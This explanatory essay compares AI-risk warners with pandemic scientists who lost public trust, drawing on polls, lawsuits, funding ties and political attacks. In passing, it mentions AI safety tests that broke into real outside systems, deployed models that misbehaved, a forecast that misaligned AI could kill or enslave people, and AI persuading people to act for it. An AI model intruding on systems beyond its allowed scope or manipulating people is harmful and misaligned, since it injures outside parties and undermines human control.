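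Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who wants AI to develop faster, has dismissed efforts to publicize the risks as "propaganda" paid for by "unaccountable dark money". Such claims about money have some basis, because a small circle of donors pays for much of the research on AI safety. The largest is Coefficient Giving, which has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how donors can do the most good. Under its old name, Open Philanthropy, it funded Event 201. It has given more than $205 million to work on advanced AI since January 2024, according to Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving. Many of the researchers, grant-makers and company staff in this field are also friends, former colleagues or spouses.

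Transformer's sources say that people generally handle these ties in good faith, but the ties create an appearance of conflicts of interest and make it easier for a whole community to share a mistake. They are still poor evidence of a hoax, because much of the funding is public and people who believe in a danger would naturally pay others to study it, as Gates did with vaccine research. On the other side, Leading the Future, a network of political committees backed by AI executives and investors, has reported raising more than $75 million.

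AI companies have also suspected their critics of having hidden backers. In 2025, during a legal fight with its co-founder Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed several non-profits that had criticized it and asked whether Musk had funded them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was himself warning about AI at the time, as were people the company's lawyers were investigating. Some of the groups replied that Musk had given them nothing and that OpenAI was trying to intimidate them.

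### Why Trump's allies chose Amodei

Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, all supported a slowdown in September, but Trump's allies focused on Amodei. That month, a memo by a political adviser outside the White House circulated inside it. The memo placed Amodei at the foundation of effective altruism and said that the movement had "built the AI-doom pipeline". It also brought up veganism, abortion and concern for shrimp, without tying them directly to Amodei. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained the memo for *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*.

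Amodei says he is not a member of the movement. His sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, has said she does not identify with the term, but her husband once led a philanthropy that funded AI safety work, so the link has some basis. Sources told Curi and Caputo that Trump's allies found Amodei an easy target because of his politics as well as his warnings, and that the White House thought Anthropic employed too many Democrats. He had also clashed with the administration over military contracts. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products.

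Trump's allies treated these men differently although they gave similar advice, much as Republicans kept trusting Deborah Birx after turning against Fauci. Amodei's quarrels with the administration probably explain much of the difference, but his message may explain part of it, since he was the first and most insistent of the executives.

*AI's man of the moment* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that within two weeks of Trump's "hoax" posts, Amodei had gone from the target of a smear campaign to a guest at a private White House dinner with the president. Relations worsened again in October. Safety tests by AI companies have caused incidents on outside systems, and officials complained that Amodei had met Trump in late September without telling him about some that affected government websites. Anthropic says it briefed the White House and the agencies after finishing its reviews. It published its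 account on a Friday evening, and *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) quotes one official as saying that the company was "hiding the ball".

Anthropic drew criticism with a draft AI safety bill. The bill would have overridden state AI laws, a step the company had broadly opposed unless strict federal rules replaced them. It also defined a catastrophe as an incident that caused at least 50 deaths. Many people saw that threshold as indifference to smaller disasters, although landmark state laws also define catastrophe by a number of deaths. An Anthropic official later retreated from parts of the bill. These complaints concern the company's conduct and would be fair whether or not its warnings are correct.

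### Two lawsuits and a dispute over human control

Company leaders' warnings can be used against them in court. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported. Competition law forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products, and Amodei had acknowledged in his essay that some kinds of coordination would need government support. But courts usually want evidence of an agreement, and similar public statements by several executives are weak evidence of one.

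On 12 November Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models. *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' statements that the technology could threaten humanity. It is reasonable to ask why a company may keep building something its own chief executive considers so dangerous, but if such suits succeed, lawyers will have a strong reason to tell executives to say less about the risks.

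A public argument followed over whether people should ever hand decisions to superintelligent AI. Axios reported on 25 November that some people at Anthropic thought humanity would do so, and in many cases should, and cited past remarks by Amodei about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Altman and Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, both said humans should stay in charge, without naming Anthropic. Amodei told Newsweek that the suggestion that he favoured surrendering human free will was "absurd". He distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car, and said AI should remain subject to democratic processes. Axios stood by its report. The accusation was odd, since Trump's allies had been calling Amodei a doomer two months earlier, but it had some basis in what he had said. His distinction answers only part of it, because many delegated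 tasks could together give AI a good deal of control.

### Violence

The most serious known attack was on a company leader, and the suspect seems to have shared the warners' fears. Early on 10 April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who was allegedly trying to break into OpenAI's headquarters, and reportedly found a document in his backpack with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. Transformer reports that he had written online about the risk of extinction from AI and had posted 34 messages in the public chat group of PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence. Within two days police also arrested two people over shots fired at the house. The two reportedly had no connection to him, and police released them while they investigated.

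People who threatened Fauci or Drosten usually thought the scientists were lying about the danger or had caused it. The suspect in the Altman case appears to have believed the warnings about AI and blamed Altman, who had given such warnings while building the technology. Many social media users with no known interest in AI extinction risk celebrated the attack, which suggests resentment of rich executives also contributed to the reaction.

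Some advocates had used violent language before. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, hired John Sherman to lead its public outreach but parted ways with him about two weeks later, when clips surfaced of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the wording and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut the work down. One attack is too few to show that warnings of extinction cause violence. Transformer points out that decades of urgent warnings about climate change did not lead to a wave of attacks on oil executives.

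### Signs of growing influence

The warners have gained influence during the same months. On 28 July 2026 staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter had 1,134 signatories that day, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), and the total later reached 1,171. They included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The request was modest, since they asked for the means to slow down rather than a slowdown itself. But it is unusual for senior staff at competing companies to tell their government that competition prevents any of them from slowing down alone.

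Six weeks later Amodei called for an actual slowdown, and Altman agreed within hours. Amodei said he had changed his position because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and because systems already in use had misbehaved in ways that would be catastrophic in more capable systems. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from studying them.

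By 30 November Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman were proposing shared limits on how far AI could surpass human intelligence. Each company would have to prove its safeguards before going further. Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep AI under human control. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said there was "no path forward without regulation".

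The main result in Washington so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is now the Trump administration's term for AI). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page document with Trump on 29 September. It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding", which means nobody can enforce it in court. Amodei said it was only "a start", while Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. According to Reuters, the White House said on 3 December that the companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month.

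Fifteen days before the accord, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. The warners can fairly claim to have moved him somewhat, although he may also have wanted credit for solving a problem that worried voters. They have had less success with Congress. In mid-September, PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described the warnings as "slamming into political intransigence", and eleven weeks later VandeHei and Allen counted no new laws.

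### What voters think

The public is worried about AI, and Republicans and Democrats are similarly worried in the surveys that give results by party. Pew Research Center asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. Gallup asked people to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as fast as possible, even with fewer rules.

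| Survey | Answer | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, November 2021 | More concerned than excited | 45% | 31% |
| Pew, June 2025 | More concerned than excited | 50% | 51% |
| Gallup, April–May 2025 | Keep the rules even if AI develops more slowly | 79% | 88% |
| Pew, spring 2025 | Trust the US to regulate AI effectively | 54% | 36% |

Pew counts independents who lean toward a party with that party's supporters. In its surveys, the parties' levels of concern about AI converged between 2021 and 2025, mainly because Democrats became more worried. The parties differ most clearly on whether they trust the government to regulate AI. That difference probably reflects who was president, as trust in the CDC later did.

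All of these surveys were done before Trump called the warnings a hoax, so they can't show whether Republican voters came to agree with him. Later polls give only a rough indication. In October 2026 Curi cited an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll in which most Americans said AI was bad for society. Democrats are less than half the population, so a good number of independents or Republicans must have agreed.

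Many people may also worry about AI and want strict rules on it without thinking that Hinton or Yudkowsky is right about extinction. According to Transformer, a 2025 poll by the Seismic Foundation found that every demographic group ranked the risk to human existence last among its worries about AI, below jobs, cyberattacks and surveillance.

Politicians are divided within both parties. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove from Trump's budget bill a measure meant to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. That October Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, joined Hinton and Bengio in signing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. Trump's administration was split over whether to rein in AI, according to Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026), which relied on another outlet's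 reporting. Republican senators have criticized AI executives for different reasons. John Curtis of Utah called the industry out of touch with ordinary Americans, while Bernie Moreno of Ohio complained to Amodei about his "panic-inducing commentary".

Democrats disagree among themselves too. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator who sits with the Democrats, met Yudkowsky and Soares in February 2026 to discuss the danger. Senator Chris Murphy wants his party to campaign against the industry's political money and data centres and to protect workers and children. Representative Ro Khanna says that people cannot trust billionaires to keep them safe, an objection that applies to Altman and Amodei even when they ask for regulation. A Democratic donor who has invested in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs are "crazy" and dangerous.

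Republican leaders have gone further than Democrats in calling the warnings themselves false, but neither party has a unified position on AI. No pollster appears to have tracked trust in Amodei, Hinton or Bengio by party, as KFF did for Fauci, so it is unknown whether the attacks of September 2026 changed what Republican voters think of the three men.

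## Whether AI warners will lose trust in the same way

Pollsters asked Americans about the dangers of AI several times in 2026, before and after Trump called the warnings a hoax on 14 September. Republicans and Democrats were about equally worried in 2025, but the newer polls suggest that their levels of worry have begun to differ.

YouGov (2026) asked Americans in May whether AI was developing too fast, and asked again about three weeks later. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September poll on the same subject by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's polling organisation. *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (YouGov, 2026) reports answers to a different question about how serious the risks are.

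| Poll in 2026 | Answer | Republicans | Democrats | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 9–11 May | AI is developing too fast | 68% | 77% | 9 points |
| YouGov, 29 May–1 June | AI is developing too fast | 66% | 71% | 5 points |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | AI is developing too fast | 54% | 76% | 22 points |
| YouGov, 18–21 September | The risks of AI are very serious | 29% | 53% | 24 points |

This looks like the early part of Fauci's decline, when Republicans lost trust in him but Democrats did not. The two pollsters use different methods, which could account for some of the change. But their figures for Democrats are close, so the difference in method would have to affect mainly Republicans. More than half of Republicans still think AI is developing too fast. People can worry about AI without trusting anyone who warns about it, so a gap in concern is only indirect evidence about trust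 in the warners.

### Why a reversal is likely

Many AI warners help build the thing they warn about, as Daszak's partners collected and altered the viruses he warned about. After a disaster, an AI company would be in a worse position than he was, because an AI system always has a maker, while a new virus can come from an animal. That possibility has kept the dispute over COVID-19's origin open for almost seven years. Investigators of an AI disaster would ask which company had built the system and what its staff had known, and they would find years of public warnings from its executives. Gates's accusers were wrong to say that he predicted the pandemic because he was preparing it, but it would be partly true to say that an AI company predicted a disaster because it was building the cause.

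Safety testing also exposes AI warners to a loss of trust. Testers deliberately look for dangerous abilities, the closest AI equivalent to checking whether a bat virus can infect human cells. Some company tests have already led to break-ins to real outside systems. If a test caused serious harm, many people would blame the testers, even if earlier tests had prevented worse harm.

People would also see the drawbacks of the restrictions that warners want, but not the benefits. Parents could see a closed school but not the deaths that closing it may have prevented. Similarly, if the government made AI companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model, people would notice the delay but could not tell whether it had prevented a catastrophe. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) describes a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw a real possibility that AI could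 destroy humanity. The same people disagreed about whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind other countries. Trump's voters were especially keen to keep a lead over China, which Trump also gives as a reason not to slow down.

The pandemic only partly supports this point, because few Americans objected to scientists' influence in the early weeks of the restrictions. A delay in training AI models would also restrict a few companies rather than every household. Resentment would probably grow only if people blamed the delay for something they had lost, such as a medical treatment or a lead over China.

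The parties can split over a risk without any single disaster or official to argue about, as they did over climate change. In 1997 about half of Republicans and half of Democrats told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008 about three-quarters of Democrats said so, but only about four in ten Republicans. The parties moved apart even though the evidence improved and scientists became more certain during those years.

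Some people working on AI risk were already worried about this precedent in 2023. They thought people had adopted the beliefs of those around them, and that forceful argument had made this worse. They hoped AI would be different because most people had no firm opinion on it yet, and they expected frightening incidents to persuade more of the public.

The comparison with climate science is limited because oil companies paid for doubt about it, while the heads of the leading AI companies give many of the AI warnings themselves. However, other AI investors spend heavily against regulation, and some opponents of climate policy have already begun to attack AI warnings. Worrall (2026) did so in *Why the AI Merchants of Doom are Dead Wrong*, published on Watts Up With That?, a blog that has long disputed mainstream climate science. Trump also linked climate and AI.

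### Why it may not happen

Worry about AI is still widespread in both parties, and neither party's leaders have much authority on the subject. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults say it is extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Two-thirds disapprove of how Trump is handling AI. A Reuters/Ipsos poll described in Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) found that most voters wanted new regulations.

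Voters have also not settled on which party to trust on AI. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a small Republican lead in a New York Times/Siena poll. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant Democratic advantage. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% said they trusted neither party to do a good job, and only about half of Republicans thought their own party would do better. Supporters are probably less likely to follow their party's position when they doubt that its leaders understand the subject.

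But the pandemic warners also started with support from both parties, and Fauci lost much of his Republican support within months. Early bipartisan support is therefore weak evidence that such support will last.

A better reason for optimism is that no official speaks for all the AI warners. Fauci became the voice of the government's response, so anyone angry about any part of it could blame him. If Amodei lost his credibility, Hinton and Bengio would still have theirs, much as Osterholm and Hatchett kept their standing while Fauci lost his. However, accusers can also turn a famous person who holds no office into a symbol, as they did with Gates, and Trump's allies have already tried this with Amodei. Distrust of one person can also spread, since Republicans lost trust in the CDC and Fauci in the same months.

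The warners and their critics also argue in public, which makes it harder to claim that they have all agreed on what to say. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey in which the AI experts who knew least about safety research were also the least worried about catastrophe. Learning about safety may make experts worry more, or experts who already worry may be more likely to read about it. Open argument avoids the mistake that Collins and Fauci made when they treated the Great Barrington authors as a fringe to be discredited. The danger is that each party can choose the experts it likes, as Republicans did when they eventually put one of the Great Barrington authors in charge of the NIH.

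Many voters already distrust the AI companies, so company leaders have less trust to lose than Fauci had. Wilkins (2026) argued in *Democrat and Republican Politicians Are Both Terrified to Go Against the AI Industry* that neither party was willing to use this distrust before the midterm elections. Distrust of companies can lead people to want stricter rules. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that respondents in several countries preferred public authority to self-regulation by companies, and safety to innovation, though elites differed from other citizens.

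The same distrust can hurt warners who have no company to promote. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, says the AI industry itself has imposed the extinction story. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, explain that such talk can help companies by making their products sound powerful, attracting staff and investors, and drawing attention away from present harms such as surveillance. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, says investors put in billions more whenever someone announces that AI will kill everyone. A voter who has learned to see such warnings as advertising may not check whether they come from Altman or Hinton.

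Company leaders therefore seem more likely than independent scientists to lose trust the way Fauci did. They have the largest stakes, they are the most famous, and the president's allies have already attacked one of them.

### If the harm does not arrive

The warners could also lose trust if years pass without a catastrophe. In 2023, after hundreds of researchers and executives had signed the statement on extinction, some people in the field feared that the warners had won attention too soon. If dangerous AI was more than ten years away, they reasoned, the public would meanwhile see AI's benefits and ordinary harms, but no extinction. By 2028 the alarm of 2023 would look silly, just as the real danger was approaching. Others replied that AI would keep doing impressive things, so few people would conclude that the worry was baseless.

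The optimists have been right so far. Interest dipped in 2025, when OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users and *MIT Technology Review* published a set of articles on correcting AI hype. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, which introduced that set's interviews with Hinton, Bengio and others, called it "a weird time to be an AI doomer". Less than a year later, the heads of the leading companies were asking for a slowdown. When Coxon resigned in September 2026, more than 100 million people reportedly read his post within a day.

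But the predicted catastrophe has not happened either, and the warners have moved their dates closer. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) quotes two of the new forecasts. The AI Futures Project expects that some time in 2027 AI will be able to match an AI company's staff at research. Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher, gives a "maybe 20%" chance that within a year misaligned AI will have killed or enslaved people, or disrupted ordinary life through something like a major war.

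A year without a disaster should only slightly reduce trust in a forecast like Shlegeris's. Suppose a reader thinks two forecasters are equally likely to be right, one who puts the risk at 20% a year and another who puts it at 1%. After one such year, the chance that the first forecaster is right falls from 50% to about 45%. After five years it is about 26%, and after ten about 11%. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the risk of extinction above 10% within a decade. If the true figure is close to 10%, there is about a 90% chance that he will seem to have raised a false alarm even though his estimate was correct.

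Few people will do this arithmetic. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, written for the British campaign Pull the Plug, already complains that technology leaders have been announcing imminent dangers for years, none of which has happened. Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, fears that people will ignore the warnings when human-level AI does arrive. Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, compares the warners to earlier prophets, such as political scientist Hans Morgenthau, who wrote in 1979 that the world was moving inevitably towards nuclear war.

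Mueller's examples show that eminent people often predict disasters that do not come. But he chose predictions that failed, so his examples can't show that an AI disaster won't come. The columnist who listed past "pandemic panics" in February 2020 made the same kind of argument and was proved wrong within weeks. People kept taking the threat of nuclear war seriously for decades although no such war came, perhaps because they could see that the weapons existed.

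The stay-at-home orders of 2020 made it impossible to check Osterholm's early forecast of deaths fairly, and a successful warning about AI would create the same problem. If governments slow AI development and nothing terrible happens, some people will say the slowdown worked and others will say it was never necessary, and there may be no way to tell who is right.

### Testing the advice

Advisers have suggested several ways for AI warners to protect their credibility. The pandemic cases support most of this advice, but each suggestion has a counterexample and a drawback.

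Osterholm's career is the best argument for having different people give warnings and set policy. He had little power over restrictions and kept his audience after a bad forecast. Gates is the main counterexample, because he had no power to close schools and still became the chief villain. Warners who stay out of policy also have less influence, since Hatchett, who had money to spend, got more done than Osterholm. Amodei warns about AI, proposes laws on it and runs a company those laws would cover. An outsider such as Bengio avoids that conflict but has no power to delay a training run.

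Daszak's failure to declare his links to Wuhan supports the advice to disclose interests early. But the Event 201 hosts named their funder and streamed the exercise, and accusers used both as evidence against them. Disclosure gives hostile readers material to quote, and it mostly helps with people who have not made up their minds.

Jacob Coxon's resignation shows how an AI warner can lose trust. Pirate Wires' *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that a public relations firm used by many safety advocates had booked his interviews, although he had said he was not working with any outside organisation. Smith's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026) repeated the claim on the conservative site RedState. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), the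 AI researcher Ben Goertzel considered Coxon sincere but saw the resignation as part of a planned media strategy.

Others claimed more than the evidence supported. Marcus, who disagrees with Coxon about extinction, objected to posts that called Coxon a Democratic operative without real proof. Using a publicist is ordinary and has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous. But if the report is correct, the denial did more damage than the firm's help could have done. Daszak's silence was damaging in the same way.

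Warners are also advised to make forecasts that could prove wrong. Osterholm did, and he kept his audience after admitting his worst error within weeks. The swine flu alarm of 1976 is evidence against this advice, because its failure taught many people to ignore the next alarm. AI warners also couldn't get credit for a correct forecast of extinction, because nobody would be left to give it. They need to forecast earlier steps, as the AI Futures Project has done for 2027, and accept that they may be publicly wrong. Bristow and colleagues suggest that opponents work together to find testable claims, which would at least stop each side from choosing only the tests it expects to pass.

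Fauci let his hopes for vaccination affect his herd immunity figures, which people took as science. That is a good reason to separate facts from value judgements. Yet Osterholm openly argued for a strict lockdown in August 2020 and did not suffer much for it. In AI, the chance of a catastrophe is a question of fact, however uncertain, while how much risk a country should accept to stay ahead of China is a value judgement. The Politico poll suggests that many Americans agree on the chance of a catastrophe but disagree on how much risk to accept. Warners who state only the facts leave the decision to politicians, who may do nothing, and their warnings may also be dull. Wennerberg complains that Shlegeris hid an alarming claim among dry qualifications, while protesters wrote plainly on their posters that AI would kill everyone.

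Bristow and colleagues recommend "surprising validators", people who agree with the other side when their own side expects them to disagree. Luciana Borio, who gave her warning while working for Trump, is an encouraging example. But Fauci had advised presidents of both parties since the 1980s and still faced a backlash. A messenger can also repel as many people as he attracts. Trump's endorsement of a vaccine, for example, put Democrats off. A broad alliance also has to include people who dislike each other. The audience at a book talk laughed when Wennerberg asked why campaigners against data centres and campaigners against extinction did not work together more.

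The last suggestion is to speak as a professional, not a celebrity, by keeping to one's subject and staying out of unrelated political fights. Fauci's remark that he represented science shows the danger of becoming the symbol of a cause. Hinton took a smaller risk at a public discussion with Bernie Sanders, when he used the invasion of the US Capitol to illustrate how an AI could get things done by persuading people. Sanders changed the subject. But warners who avoid fame may not be heard. Osterholm went on Joe Rogan's podcast and reached millions of people who would never have read his articles. Many scientists also received abuse despite being little known.

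People also disagree about how harshly AI warners should speak about their opponents. *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety* criticizes Yudkowsky for telling the US secretary of war that AI company leaders would discard him "like used toilet paper" if they could. It argues that people who expect to be enemies are less likely to look for a deal. Some readers replied that a person who believes a company may kill everyone should say so, and that politeness would make the belief look insincere. The pandemic gives little support to either view. Fauci ended up in a quarrel with Trump after trying for months to avoid one, and Trump largely ignored Osterholm, who criticized him openly.

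### Signs that a reversal has begun

Hostile articles alone are weak evidence that AI warners are losing trust, because a few writers can produce them whatever the public thinks. Pinsker (2026), in *Welcome to the Age of Psyops*, treated the AI warnings as a psychological operation the day after Trump's posts, but that shows only that the idea existed. Changes in what a party's ordinary supporters believe, and in what officials do, would be stronger evidence.

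| Sign | Pandemic precedent | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One pollster finds the party gap widening on a repeated question | The gap in trust in Fauci grew from 8 to 30 points in four months | Possible: the gap was larger in September, but the pollster was different |
| Supporters of one party stop trusting a particular warner | Republicans turned against Fauci before Birx | Unknown, for lack of regular polls |
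| Congress divides by party over AI safety | The 8–7 vote to hold Fauci in contempt | Both parties remain divided internally |
| Officials seek warners' private messages | The publication of Fauci's notes | The best-known subpoenas came from OpenAI, in a lawsuit |
| A warner's own allies turn on him | Democrats criticized Daszak at his hearing | Some critics of AI companies already call the warnings hype |
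| Accusers say that warners staged a real incident | "Plandemic" and Event 201 | A few websites have suggested it could happen |
| A well-known forecast passes its date | The 1976 swine flu | The AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 |

Some of these signs are ambiguous. Republicans might worry less about AI because safety had improved, or because they had decided that China was the greater danger, without thinking any worse of Hinton. A pollster could distinguish between these explanations by asking about the risk, the proposed restrictions and a few named warners in the same survey, and repeating it every few months. Ideally, the first survey would take place before any disaster. The main polls on Fauci began in March 2020, when the pandemic had already made him famous, so they can't show how much of his early support came from the crisis.
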